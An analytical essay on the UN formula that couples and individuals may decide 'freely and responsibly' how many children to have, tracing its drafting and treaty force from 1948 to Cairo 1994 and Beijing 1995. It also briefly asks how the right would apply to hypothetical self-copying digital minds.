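# The right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, and its application to digital minds that copy themselves

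## What do the texts say, and how binding are they?

Since 1968, governments meeting under the United Nations have held that people have a basic right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart to have them. Later United Nations texts have kept the two adverbs together. "Freely" leaves the decision to the parents, but "responsibly" suggests that they answer for it to someone, and nobody specified whom in 1968. The historian Roman Birke, in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*, calls the pairing contradictory and reports that United Nations officials argued over its meaning for years without settling it.

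Applying the formula to digital minds is new and so far hypothetical. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests might matter for its own sake; philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any exists today. A copy is a second running instance of such a mind, started from the same stored state. A digital mind with access to its own stored state and some spare hardware could start a copy of itself, then a hundred more the same afternoon. Pregnancy, money and years of care have always kept human families below that scale without help from the law, so a right to children with no number attached is fairly modest for humans. For a copying mind, almost the only limit would be the price of hardware. If each copy is a new mind with needs of its own, the word "responsibly" has to provide nearly all the limits on what "freely" allows. Governments wrote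 all of these texts for human beings, so applying the right to digital minds is an inference, and some of its steps could fail. For example, a copy may not be a child.

### A family, but no number

The United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) on 10 December 1948, twenty years before the "freely and responsibly" formula. Under Article 16, men and women "of full age" have the right to marry and found a family, whatever their race, nationality or religion, and they have equal rights in the marriage and when it ends. Both spouses must consent freely. Under the article's last paragraph, society and the state owe protection to the family, as "the natural and fundamental group unit of society".

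Nothing in Article 16 concerns the number of children, their spacing, or the choice to have none. Birke, who cites the drafting records, finds that in 1947 and 1948 the Commission on Human Rights set no limit on the right and did not discuss population growth. The drafters did not decide whether there was a right to unlimited children, because the subject did not come up. Advocates of population control began to cite Article 16 only in the 1960s, and Birke regards their use of it as a clear break with how people had understood it.

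Utrecht University's *Article 16* places the wording in its historical context. Most people then saw marriage as the condition for having a family, expected children to follow, and regarded the family as a building block of society as much as a private choice. If society owes the family protection because the family is its basic unit, a government might conclude that society also has a stake in the family's size. Article 16 neither supports nor rules out that conclusion.

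Article 29 of the Universal Declaration, under which everyone "has duties to the community", comes closest to the later word "responsibly". It permits a democratic society to limit rights by law, but solely to secure the rights of others and to meet "the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare". The drafters did not list the duties, and Birke observes that their content has shifted with the politics of whoever was interpreting them. Article 29 covers every right in the Declaration, including the right to found a family. A government that wants to cap family size can therefore cite the general welfare, while a couple who object can cite the word "solely" and ask the government to show that its law serves only the permitted ends. Under Article 25, children have a claim to the same social protection whether or not their parents were married, so they lose none of it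 when a parent departs from the expected order.

States then put the right into treaties. European governments included a right to marry in Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. The worldwide treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in force since 23 March 1976. Its Article 23, reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to marry and found a family*, mostly repeats the 1948 Universal Declaration. It calls the family society's fundamental unit, gives people (now those of "marriageable age") the right to marry and found one, and requires free and full consent. The fourth paragraph adds that states must take appropriate steps to ensure "equality of rights and responsibilities of spouses", and must provide for the protection of any children when a marriage ends. The 1948 text mentioned spouses' equal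 rights but not their responsibilities. The addition concerns how a couple share the work and decisions of a marriage, though, and the article still doesn't mention the number of children.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes interpretations of it. In *CCPR General comment No. 19* (1990), the committee interpreted the right to "found a family" as implying, "in principle", the possibility to procreate and live together, and added that family planning policies should not be discriminatory or compulsory. It declined to give a standard definition of the family because the concept differs between states and even between regions of one state. Where a state's own law and practice treat a group of people as a family, the state must protect that group. Each state therefore partly determines what the binding treaty protects. The phrase "found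 a family" also does not settle how many children the right covers, since a couple with one child has already founded a family.

### Where the formula itself binds

The formula entered a treaty on 18 December 1979, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). Article 16(1)(e) requires states that join to ensure that men and women have "the same rights to decide freely and responsibly" about the "number and spacing of their children", as well as access to the information, education and means they need to use those rights.

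CEDAW is a treaty against discrimination, and Article 16 gives a wife "the same" right to decide as her husband. On a strict reading, a state that limited both spouses to two children would comply, because it would treat them alike. On a fuller reading, the clause presupposes a right to decide, since a duty to give people the means of exercising a right makes little sense if the right does not exist. The fuller reading seems better, but the wording does not compel it.

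In (d), on the rights and responsibilities of parents, and in (f), on guardianship and adoption, CEDAW provides that the interests of the children "shall be paramount". It includes no such provision in (e), on how many children to have, perhaps because a child who does not exist yet was thought to have no interests to rank. The only basis in (e) for expecting parents to weigh anything is the word "responsibly", which the treaty does not define.

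The United Nations' later *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* uses the same formula as CEDAW. In Article 23, governments recognise the rights of disabled people to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children, and undertake to provide the means to exercise those rights. The next line secures their fertility "on an equal basis with others", which would cover sterilisation that a state imposes only on disabled people. Recognising a right outright is stronger than promising men and women the same right, as CEDAW does. But Article 23, like CEDAW's article, opens with a duty to eliminate discrimination, and neither treaty plainly gives the right to everybody.

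CEDAW binds only states that ratify or accede to it. On ratifying, a government may enter a reservation rejecting all or part of a provision, as long as the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must report on its progress within a year and then at least every four years. Two states that disagree about what an article means can go to arbitration and, if they cannot agree within six months on how to arbitrate, to the International Court of Justice. A state may opt out of that procedure when it joins. The treaty's duties are legally binding on its parties, but a court may never enforce them.

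### Declarations, programmes and comments

A text's title has little bearing on whether it is legally binding. Under the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty in the broad sense is a written agreement governed by international law, made by states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, and intended to create legal rights and duties. Covenants and conventions are both treaties in this sense.

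States usually do not intend declarations to be legally binding. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as a generally non-binding statement of principles that may have political or moral force and that states do not sign or ratify. The General Assembly offered the Universal Declaration as "a common standard of achievement" for peoples and governments to strive towards.

A rule can bind states without a treaty if they have long practised it and accept it as law. The *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the Universal Declaration as an example. The Declaration was not originally intended to bind, but its provisions may have reflected customary law or become part of it later. The governments that met at Tehran in 1968 went further, announcing in the United Nations' *Proclamation of the Teheran, 1968* that the Declaration "constitutes an obligation for the members of the international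 community". The proclamation is itself non-binding, so it could not make the Declaration binding, but it is some evidence of what governments thought they owed. If Article 16 has become custom, it gives a right to found a family but does not mention the number of children.

The formula also appears in two texts from the Tehran conference. Paragraph 16 of the Proclamation applies it to parents, and Resolution XVIII, on the human rights aspects of family planning, applies it to couples. *International Conference on Human Rights*, a page by UNFPA, the United Nations' population fund, records that representatives of 84 states adopted the Proclamation by consensus and counts it as the first global agreement to affirm the right. The page uses "agreement" in its everyday sense, not to mean a treaty. No state ratified either text, and Birke states that the resolution was not binding.

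The United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1994), adopted in Cairo, is a set of recommendations that governments agree on together and then carry out, or fail to carry out, at home. Principle 8 applies the formula to "all couples and individuals". At the head of the same chapter, the governments wrote that carrying out the recommendations is "the sovereign right of each country", consistent with its own laws and development priorities and with respect for its people's religious and ethical values, but that this must also conform with universally recognised human rights. According to the *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations talks, delegates fought over this paragraph more than any other in the chapter. They were still negotiating on 12 September, the day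 before the conference adopted the whole Programme. The resulting compromise lets a government cite the first half of the sentence and its critics cite the second.

In paragraph 1.15 of the Programme of Action the governments also declared that the conference "does not create any new international human rights". Reluctant governments can cite this to argue that Cairo added nothing to what they already owed. Advocates of reproductive rights reply that if Cairo created nothing, the rights it affirmed must have existed beforehand. In support, the Center for Reproductive Rights (2018), an advocacy group, quotes paragraph 7.3, where the governments wrote that reproductive rights "embrace certain human rights that are already recognized" in national laws and international documents. The group holds that the conference texts tie reproductive rights to duties that governments already have under treaties.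 This argument is only as strong as the earlier document it relies on. Against a state that has joined CEDAW without a relevant reservation, advocates can rely on Article 16(1)(e), which gives them a strong case apart from the difficulty over "the same rights". Against a state outside CEDAW, they have to rely on the right to found a family or on custom, and either requires much more argument.

The legal force of treaty-body comments is harder to determine, because they interpret a binding treaty but are not binding in the same way. For example, Article 17 of CEDAW sets up a committee of experts, 18 at first and 23 once 35 states had joined. Member states elect the experts, who serve in their personal capacity. Under Article 21, the committee may make "suggestions and general recommendations" after examining states' reports. Nothing in the article obliges a government to accept a recommendation.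 Ignoring one would still be unwise, since the experts who wrote it, or their successors, will examine that government's next report. A government that thinks the committee has misread the treaty may send comments, which the committee must print in its report to the General Assembly.

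## Why did the 1968 Tehran conference add "responsibly"?

In 1948, Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognised a right to found a family. Birke found that its drafters had not addressed family size. In 1968, the Tehran conference cited Article 16 in the preamble to Resolution XVIII, then recognised couples' right to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children. Governments made most of this change between December 1966 and May 1968, in response to population growth.

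### From founding a family to choosing its size

William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, both published in the late 1940s, predicted that continued population growth would end human civilisation, and a growing number of biologists and economists voiced similar fears. The United Nations did little about population growth until the mid-1960s. Catholic and communist countries regularly rejected proposals there to influence how many children people had, and Western officials worried that supporting birth control abroad would hand the Soviet Union a propaganda victory. Private American bodies such as the Ford and Rockefeller foundations instead funded the Population Council, founded by John D. Rockefeller III, and the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), a network of family planning associations with branches in 52 countries.

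In its campaign before Tehran, the IPPF connected family planning to Article 16, which had promised the family protection in 1948. It argued that "too many children and too little resources" often destroy family life, so a government that protects the family should help people limit its size.

On 18 November 1966 Rockefeller took his project, a joint declaration by heads of government, to U Thant, the UN Secretary-General. Philippe de Seynes and Julia Henderson, two senior UN officials for economic and social affairs, also attended the meeting. The declaration referred to human rights only briefly, but by Birke's account the people at the meeting agreed that those few words should become its main selling point. The arrangement suited U Thant, who wanted the United Nations to act on population and could back a private declaration without asking delegations to vote. He agreed to present it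 on 10 December, the anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Indira Gandhi of India, Tito of Yugoslavia and Tage Erlander of Sweden were among the signatories of the *Statement on Population by World Leaders*. It opens with world peace, then names unplanned population growth as another great threat, less visible but just as immediate. The world's population had reached one billion only in the middle of the nineteenth century but had added its third billion in thirty years, and at that rate the leaders expected nearly seven billion by 2000. Halfway through the statement, they wrote that they believed most parents wanted the knowledge and means to plan their families, and that the chance to decide the "number and spacing" of one's children was a basic human right. The statement does not use the words "freely" or "responsibly".

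The signatories probably saw no need to add "responsibly". If parents already want smaller families and lack only contraceptives and advice, a government can slow population growth by supplying both and letting people choose. This doesn't work where well-informed parents want seven children. In his press statement, U Thant took much the same position as the signatories. He asked the United Nations to give weight to "the right of parents to determine the numbers of their children", and added that in many cases the food shortage could not be solved without moderating population growth. In an essay two years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin attacked the idea that families should have the final decision on their size.

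Accounts date the declaration to either 1966 or 1967, and both dates are probably right. A U.S. State Department memorandum confirms that U Thant released it on 10 December 1966. A second memorandum, by Claxton, in *World Leaders' Declaration on Population*, describes a plan for another announcement in late summer, with President Johnson among the new signatories. *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council*, a profile by the population research organisation PRB, gives the date as 1967 and the number of signatories as thirty, including Johnson.

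On 12 December, two days after the first release, de Seynes introduced population to the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The committee agreed a text the next day, and the full Assembly adopted it on 17 December as *Resolution 2211 (XXI)* (1966). The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1966), gives the text, under which nations are sovereign in making their own population policies, "with due regard to the principle" that family size "should be the free choice of each individual family". This principle was in the preamble, and the Assembly did not yet call it a right. The committee also recorded its understanding that the United Nations would give only technical advice and training, and would bear families' free choice in mind when doing so.

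Resolution 2211 therefore already balanced free choice against a collective interest, in the form of state sovereignty. It placed a fairly weak duty on governments, to give "due regard" to parents' choice, and none on parents.

The debate on that text foreshadowed the one in Tehran. In the UN General Assembly's *Second Committee, 1099th Meeting* (1966), the Ukrainian delegate, Kochubei, argued that advanced countries had overcome backwardness without birth control, and warned the United Nations against treating population as the main cause of poverty. The Syrian delegate wanted bold action in over-populated developing countries but thought under-populated ones should encourage high growth. The delegate of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) said that nearly 42 per cent of his country's people were under fifteen and that its population would double in twenty-five years. The committee still adopted the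 draft without objection.

### Three weeks in Tehran

The International Conference on Human Rights met from 22 April to 13 May 1968 to review the twenty years since the Universal Declaration. Accounts differ on how many states attended. The conference's own record, the United Nations' *Final Act of the International Conference on Human Rights* (1968), lists 84 by name. Birke gives 83, which would be the total without the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, but he does not explain his figure. Momtaz (2009), in *Proclamation of Teheran*, an introduction for the UN's legal library, gives 120, which is hard to reconcile with the list.

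In April 1968 the IPPF wrote to the preparatory committee asking it to put population growth on the agenda. U Thant commissioned a study of family planning and human rights from the French demographer Alfred Sauvy, and reminded delegates of Rockefeller's declaration in his opening address. Most delegates had come to argue about other things, chiefly South Africa, colonialism and the Middle East after the 1967 war.

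Population came up in the full conference on 29 April, after the Swedish delegate described family planning as a woman's right. The Cuban delegate, Carlos Alfaras, replied that imperialists had taken up the theory of a "population explosion" because they "wished to put an end to poverty by eliminating the poor", and that nobody yet knew enough to put a limit on how many people the earth could support. No delegate answered him. Over that day and the next, the Belgian delegate listed overpopulation among the world's dangers, and the Pakistani delegate called unchecked growth a major obstacle to better living standards in developing countries.

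On 1 May ten governments submitted a draft of Resolution XVIII to the conference's Second Committee: Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Morocco, Tunisia, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Chile. All ten had signed Rockefeller's declaration, and seven had also sponsored Resolution 2211. After little debate the committee adopted the draft by 49 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions. No record shows who abstained. The other 28 of the 84 delegations, a third of the conference, took no part in this vote, which was the first to put "responsibly" beside "freely".

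When the committee's resolution reached the full conference on 12 May, only Petr Nedbailo, for Ukraine, spoke against it. He denied that population growth had a decisive influence on the exercise of human rights "in the sense of the text". Kochubei had made nearly the same objection in New York. In Birke's account, Nedbailo and Alfaras objected to blaming poverty on the number of children the poor have, not to couples deciding for themselves or having to do so responsibly.

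### The right and the paragraphs around it

In the preamble to Resolution XVIII, the governments cited the UN Charter, Article 16, Resolution 2211 with its "free choice of each individual family", decisions of UNESCO and the World Health Assembly, the 1965 population conference in Belgrade, and Rockefeller's declaration. They also noted that the Commission on the Status of Women had begun to study family planning. The study's final report came out seven years later, which Birke takes as a sign that women's rights were not the main concern in 1968.

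Four numbered paragraphs follow.

1. Rapid population growth "in some areas of the world" makes hunger and poverty harder to fight and slows progress towards adequate food, housing, medical care and schooling, "thereby impairing the full realization of human rights".
2. Moderating growth "in such areas" would offer greater opportunities for enjoying human rights.
3. Deciding "freely and responsibly" on the "number and spacing" of children is a basic human right of couples, who are also entitled to adequate education and information.
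4. Member states and UN bodies should give close attention to what the rapid increase in world population means for human rights.

The wording doesn't require "responsibly" to mean "with population growth in mind", though readers will naturally take it that way because the third paragraph follows two about the harm from that growth. The governments didn't link the harm to the right with "therefore" or "provided that". They set no number of children, and in the fourth paragraph they asked only for attention, not for limits on births. "Responsibly" also qualifies "decide", so it is about how a couple reach their decision. A couple could think carefully about their income, their health and their neighbours, and still responsibly decide to have six children.

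Geography is also a problem for the population reading. The first two paragraphs treat growth as a problem in some areas, but the third covers couples everywhere. If acting responsibly means helping to slow growth, a couple in a country with a stable population would seem to have no such responsibility, yet the word applies to them too.

The conference also adopted the Proclamation of Tehran on 13 May, the day after the resolution. In paragraph 16, the Proclamation describes the protection of "the family and of the child" as a continuing concern of the international community. It then declares that parents have a basic human right to decide, again "freely and responsibly", how many children to have and how far apart. None of its nineteen paragraphs mentions population growth.

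Replacing "couples" with "parents" changes who holds the right. Read literally, "parents" leaves out a couple who have no children and want none, although they too are deciding on a number. "Couples" includes them but leaves out single people. The two words are easy to confuse. Carl Wahren, a former Secretary General of the IPPF who later worked on UN population conferences, quotes the Proclamation as saying "couples".

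The meaning of "responsibly" depends mostly on the text around it. Next to the protection of the child, it reads most easily as a duty to one's own children, to have no more than one can look after, but after two paragraphs on hunger and living standards, it reads as a duty to everyone else. For human parents the two duties often require the same thing, since a family short of food may well live in a country short of food. They could differ for a digital mind with ample hardware, which might provide well for every copy it made and still leave too little computing power for others.

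### Where the word came from

Birke does not say who put "responsibly" into the draft. Much of the rest of paragraph 3 resembles Rockefeller's declaration and Resolution 2211. The declaration contains "basic human right" and "number and spacing", and its "knowledge" is close to "education and information". The resolution's "free choice" is close to "freely". Neither text contains "responsibly", so the sponsors, or somebody advising them, added it between December 1966 and 1 May 1968.

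The usual explanation is worry about overpopulation. *What does a right to family planning mean?*, from the socially conservative advocacy group C-Fam, attributes the word to rising concern about population growth and calls it a "necessary counterpoint" to "freely", but quotes nobody involved in the drafting. It also cites Jonathan Lieberson's observation that "freely and responsibly" can mean almost anything a reader wishes, from a defence of a couple who choose twelve children to a rule confining them to "a socially desirable population size".

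The resolution's two opening paragraphs, its ten sponsors and the IPPF's lobbying are good evidence that concern about population growth was the reason for the resolution as a whole, but weaker evidence that it was the reason for the word "responsibly". Rockefeller's declaration expressed at least as much alarm about growth without using the word, so alarm alone doesn't explain it. Perhaps the sponsors were less sure than Rockefeller that free couples would choose small families. India, one of the ten, had included measures against population growth in its five-year plan of 1951, and in 1959 its deputy foreign minister, Lakshmi Menon, declared that parents were not entitled to leave "an indefinite number of children" for the state to look after. A government that held this view would want something in the text to balance "freely", but no document shows that India asked for this.

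Another possible origin of the word is Article 29 of the Universal Declaration, which sets out duties to the community. After Tehran, UN leaders and agencies such as UNESCO cited the article when they argued that communities may limit the number of children. Birke's source for this is a UN memorandum of March 1973, almost five years after the vote, so it is evidence of how officials later read the word. The sponsors cited Article 16 in the preamble but not Article 29, which would be strange if they had taken the word from there. Other officials defended individual choice and rejected the Article 29 reading.

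The most likely source of the word is the family planning movement. Wahren recalls that the people who pioneered family planning after the Second World War worked in the name of "responsible parenthood", and names as his mentor Elise Ottesen-Jensen, who helped found the IPPF in 1952. By responsibility they meant first that every child should have a reasonable chance of a decent life, with enough food and clothing, schooling, housing and eventually a job. They also considered the community and later generations. Wahren took part in the movement and was writing long afterwards to argue that it had forgotten responsibility, so he had a motive to stress it. But the IPPF already used the phrase and was lobbying the conference in the weeks before the vote, so it had an opportunity to promote the idea there. If the word did come from the movement, it probably meant a duty to one's own children before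 any duty about national population growth.

When the UN General Assembly's Third Committee debated the right later in 1968, one delegate used the same language to put parents ahead of society. He maintained that the right of parents to determine the number of their children "took precedence over the rights of society as a whole", and he spoke of "responsible parents" making wise decisions in decent social and economic circumstances. In his view, society had a duty to provide the conditions for parents to act responsibly, but parents were not obliged to have smaller families for society's sake.

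Catholic teaching had its own idea of responsible parenthood. *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), from the Second Vatican Council, taught that married couples should make their own judgement before God about having children, weighing their own good, the good of the children they have and may yet have, and the interests of society and the Church. Pope Paul VI's encyclical *Populorum Progressio* (1967) repeated much of this, saying that parents decide how many children to have in view of their responsibilities to God, themselves, the children they already have and their community. Both texts are very close to "freely and responsibly", since they leave the decision to the parents and hold them answerable to others for it.

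The Tehran sponsors could have known these texts, and a phrase that echoed Catholic teaching might have made Catholic governments more willing to let the resolution through. But neither Birke nor C-Fam reports any such influence, so the resemblance is only a parallel unless records show a link. The two traditions also disagreed about means, since the IPPF promoted contraceptives and Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in *Humanae Vitae* in July 1968, about two months after the conference. The Holy See sent a delegation to Tehran, led by Theodore Hesburgh, the president of the University of Notre Dame. Paul VI's message to the conference quoted both *Gaudium et Spes* and *Populorum Progressio* on discrimination, violence and human brotherhood, but did not mention family size.

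## How did the formula change between Tehran and Cairo?

Resolution XVIII gave the right to couples, offered them education and information, and did not explain "responsibly". Governments reworded the sentence at five more United Nations conferences up to 1995 and kept "freely" and "responsibly" every time. Two of the conferences were on women, in Mexico City in 1975 and in Beijing in 1995. The other three were on population. At Bucharest in August 1974, governments adopted the United Nations' *World Population Plan of Action*. The United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population, 1984* (1984) contains the declaration they adopted in Mexico City that year, and its *Report of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1995) contains the Cairo Programme of Action.

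| Text | Who decides | What they decide | What they are entitled to | Explanation of "responsibly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran 1968, Resolution XVIII | "couples" | "number and spacing" | "adequate education and information" | none |
| Bucharest 1974, paragraph 14(f) | "all couples and individuals" | "number and spacing" | "information, education and means" | "needs of their living and future children, and their responsibilities towards the community" |
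| Mexico City 1975, women's conference | "every couple and every individual" | "whether or not to have children", and their number and spacing | "information, education and means" | none |
| Mexico City 1984, paragraph 13 | "all couples and individuals" | "number and spacing" | "information, education and means" | "best interests" of living and future children; "responsibility towards the community" |
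| Cairo 1994, Principle 8 | "all couples and individuals" | "number and spacing" | "information, education and means" | none |
| Cairo 1994, paragraph 7.3 | "all couples and individuals" | "number, spacing and timing" | "information and means" | the 1974 wording, as something people "should take into account" |
| Beijing 1995, paragraph 95 | "all couples and individuals" | "number, spacing and timing" | as in Cairo, paragraph 7.3 | as in Cairo, paragraph 7.3 |

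### From parents to individuals

The governments at Tehran wrote of the right of "parents" in the Proclamation and of "couples" in the resolution, and for some years neither term became standard. The General Assembly went back to "parents" in its Declaration on Social Progress and Development of 11 December 1969. Delegates at Bucharest were still using several terms, as the drafts in the conference report show (United Nations, 1975). India and eleven other governments used "parents" in a resolution on the status of women. Algeria's resolution on the family gave the right to "the couple and the individual". Mexico's resolution on population policies used "parents" in one paragraph and "individuals and couples" in another. The committee that dealt with the family adopted all three resolutions without a vote.

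The question did come to a vote in the separate working group that revised the Plan of Action. The text in front of the group gave the right to "individuals" alone, but the chairman offered members only two replacements, "couples and individuals" and "couples". The first, which kept unmarried people in the formula, won by 48 votes to 41, with 6 abstentions. The full conference then adopted the Plan by consensus, although the Holy See declined to join.

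Delegates may not have weighed every word. Pakistan's delegate complained at the end that the group had adopted most of its amendments "under the stress of physical fatigue and pressure of time". The Plan's background section still refers to "the right of couples to have the number of children they desire", without "freely" or "responsibly".

The wording "couples and individuals" covers people without a partner. It also gives each partner a right in addition to the couple's, whereas "couples" alone assumes that two people reach one decision. None of the conference texts ranks these rights, so a husband who wants a fourth child and a wife who does not can both cite the formula. The change also matters for any holder of the right that reproduces alone, such as a digital mind that copies itself. That mind has no partner, so the right might apply to it only because the formula includes individuals.

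In 1975 Helvi Sipilä, who according to Birke had become the first woman elected deputy secretary-general of the United Nations in 1972, presented a study of family planning and women's rights. The Commission on the Status of Women had only begun this study when the Tehran conference met. Sipilä wanted each woman, rather than the couple, to have the right to use contraception and decide how many children to have. Governments have never written that into the formula. At the women's conference in Mexico City that summer, they gave the right to "every couple and every individual", which is neutral between the partners. Birke credits this conference with adding individuals to the Tehran wording, but governments had already done so at Bucharest ten months earlier.

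Birke attributes the resolution's longest-lasting effect to the international women's movement. The movement became influential inside and outside the United Nations in the 1970s. Family planning organisations were receptive to it, partly because some of their leaders felt that their campaigns were not reaching enough people and came to think that women with education and new social roles would want fewer children anyway. Ruth Dixon-Mueller, who worked closely with Sipilä on the 1975 study, argued similarly in 1993 that a policy centred on women's social advancement could legitimise population regulation, make it more effective, and win over people who cared about human rights and reproductive freedom.

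This may help explain how governments worried about population growth could accept a right for individuals. If they expected women's freedom to lead to smaller families, they did not have to choose between the two. It also means the change in who held the right is poor evidence that governments had stopped caring about population growth.

### The means, and the choice to have none

At Tehran, the only support couples had a right to in making this decision was "adequate education and information." The General Assembly's 1969 declaration added that families should have "the knowledge and the means necessary" to exercise the right. At Bucharest, governments put "means" into the right itself, where it has stayed.

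Ireland shows why the missing word, "means", could matter. Selling, buying or importing contraceptives was illegal in Ireland until 1980. Birke reports that the Irish Family Planning Association wrote to the prime minister arguing that the ban violated internationally established human rights, and cited the Tehran resolution in its guide to family planning methods. The resolution was a weak basis for that argument, because a government that taught couples about contraception but forbade them to buy any could claim to have met the 1968 wording. It could hardly claim to have met the 1974 wording, which included a right to the means.

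The Bucharest Plan used "means" to cover more than contraception. Paragraph 6 described couples who had more children than they wanted, because of poverty, social norms, poor knowledge or a lack of contraceptives, and couples who had fewer than they wanted, for economic or biological reasons. It said that the urgency of each problem depended on the country. A couple who cannot conceive therefore have some claim to help under the same words as a couple who want no more children.

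The women's conference of 1975 added the right to decide "whether or not to have children", which the word "parents" in the Proclamation of Tehran had left in doubt. Governments left this addition out of the formula in 1984 and again in Principle 8 at Cairo. But the definition of reproductive health in paragraph 7.2 of the Cairo text includes the freedom to decide "if, when and how often" to reproduce.

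Paragraph 7.3, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reproduces in full, made two smaller changes. It added "timing" to "number" and "spacing", so the right now plainly covers when to have a first child, which "spacing" alone did not. It also omitted "education" from the list of things people are entitled to, although Principle 8 still includes it. The omission looks like a drafting accident, since later in the same paragraph the governments ask for full attention to the educational needs of adolescents.

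### What "responsibly" asks for

In 1974, six years after the word "responsibly" appeared in the formula, governments explained it in paragraph 14(f) of the Plan of Action. Couples and individuals decide responsibly when they take into account their "responsibilities towards the community" as well as the needs of their "living and future children".

The part about children is fairly clear. "Their" future children are the ones the couple may still have, so the needs of a child who does not exist yet count for something. A couple with three children should consider how a fourth would affect those three and what life the fourth would have. These words do not cover later generations in general, which can be included only under the couple's responsibilities towards the community.

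The half about the community is much less clear. It explains responsibility in terms of "responsibilities" but does not list any. "Community" might mean a village, a nation or everyone alive. The duty also does not always favour having fewer children. In paragraph 7 of the Plan, governments wrote that individual reproductive behaviour and the needs of society "should be reconciled", but did not decide which should give way. They then noted that some countries were trying to reduce population growth while others wanted slightly larger families. In a country that wanted larger families, a couple might have a third child for the community's sake.

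The verb is also mild, since people can take something into account and then decide against it. The clause therefore leaves as much room as the 1968 wording did for a considered decision to have six children. It does not address whether a government may go further and set a limit.

Brazil tried to delete the whole explanation, and the working group refused by 70 votes to 7, with 10 abstentions. The report does not give Brazil's reasons. By contrast, the vote on "couples and individuals" was narrow. Delegates at Bucharest disagreed about who had the right, but most accepted that whoever had it should consider other people.

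Before the conference, a U.S. State Department memorandum listed principles that the American delegation would seek to add, "subtly rather than blatantly". One was a right to whatever information and means people need to choose the size of their families, together with "the obligation to do so responsibly". This was firmer than paragraph 14(f) of the Plan, which contains no "obligation", only a "responsibility" that takes certain things into account. The wording is similar enough to suggest American influence, but it does not show that Americans wrote the clause, and the conference report names no drafter.

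In 1974 Algeria, which rejected population control as a cure for poverty, also accepted the idea of responsibility. Its draft resolution on the family condemned any "Malthusian approach" to population, meaning one that blames poverty on the number of the poor. The first version gave couples and individuals "full freedom to choose the size of their family" and required states to respect their decisions. After consultations Algeria changed this to full freedom to choose "in a responsible manner", and kept the duty on states. This counts against reading "responsible" as a code for having fewer children.

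Ten years later, in Mexico City, governments rewrote the explanation. In the 1984 United Nations declaration, people decide "freely, responsibly and without coercion", and it is the only one of these texts to put the ban on coercion beside the two adverbs. It also replaces the "needs" of living and future children with their "best interests", which is a harder test. Parents might meet the needs of six children, with enough food and a school place for each, and still find it difficult to show that the sixth was in the best interests of the other five. The new wording is vaguer in one respect, because it says the interests of the children and the responsibility towards the community "should be taken into account" without specifying by whom. The natural reading is that the couple should do it, but a government could claim a part in it too. At Cairo, governments returned to "needs" and made the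 people who hold the right the subject of "take into account".

### Two versions at Cairo

The Cairo Programme of Action states the formula twice. Principle 8 is mostly about health, covering everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health and then health services. It ends with the formula and doesn't mention children's needs or the community. Paragraph 7.3 repeats the formula and adds a recommendation that people exercising the right "should take into account" the same two things as in 1974, their children's needs and the community.

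No report of the talks explains why Principle 8 lacks the clause. It may have been dropped to shorten the text. Canada told the conference that delegates meeting in New York in July had agreed to have fewer principles and to merge some of them, and merging texts tends to remove subordinate clauses. Or some delegations may not have wanted duties among the principles. El Salvador asked for the rights in Principle 1 to have matching duties, and the final Principle 1 has none. Other principles do give parents duties to their children. Principle 10 gives parents primary responsibility for a child's education, and Principle 11 gives children a right to care from parents, families and society. But no principle includes a duty to the community in choosing the size of one's family.

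The two passages also treat coercion differently. Under Principle 8, "reproductive health-care programmes" should offer their services "without any form of coercion". Read narrowly, this covers a clinic that pressures women into sterilisation but perhaps not a tax on third children. Paragraph 7.3, which also reminds people of their responsibilities towards the community, protects them more broadly by giving everyone a right to make decisions about reproduction "free of discrimination, coercion and violence".

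The phrase "without any form of coercion" in Principle 8 came from China, which had a one-child policy at the time. China proposed adding it on 5 September, the first day of the conference, and also proposed deleting a reference to some specific forms of coercion, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name. A ban on every form of coercion is broader on paper than any list, but a list would have been harder to get round, because a government accused of a listed practice could only deny the facts. Under a general ban, it can also argue that the practice is not coercion.

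The same day, Iran asked for "individuals" to be deleted from one of the principles in a draft by the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, and El Salvador suggested "persons" instead. The main argument came on Saturday 10 September, when more than 70 delegates spoke about what became paragraph 7.3. Many Central American and Muslim delegates wanted "individuals" removed. Zimbabwe's delegate replied that this would take away the right of individuals to remain celibate, and he did not think the Holy See would be happy about that. He said individuals also needed to be able to refuse sexual advances because of the risk of AIDS, other infections or unwanted pregnancy. The Chair agreed that the individual's right was as much about saying "no" as saying "yes", and pointed out that "couples and individuals", narrowly adopted at Bucharest in 1974, had been accepted language since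 then.

Zimbabwe's reply was clever because it relied on the opponents' own commitments. A church that asks its priests to be celibate can hardly hold that only couples may decide about having children. But it does not follow that an unmarried person has a right to have children. The objectors probably minded that claim most, and the reply did not address it.

Delegates at Cairo kept the word "individuals" in paragraph 7.3, but they settled the paragraph only after agreeing on two other matters. First, they defined reproductive health care to include sexual health, which let them delete "sexual health" in many other places. Second, they added paragraph 7.1, under which the chapter on reproductive rights is "especially guided" by the document's principles, and in particular by their opening paragraph, which makes implementation "the sovereign right of each country". A government that opposes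 a right for unmarried people can therefore cite its own laws and its people's religious values when it applies the chapter.

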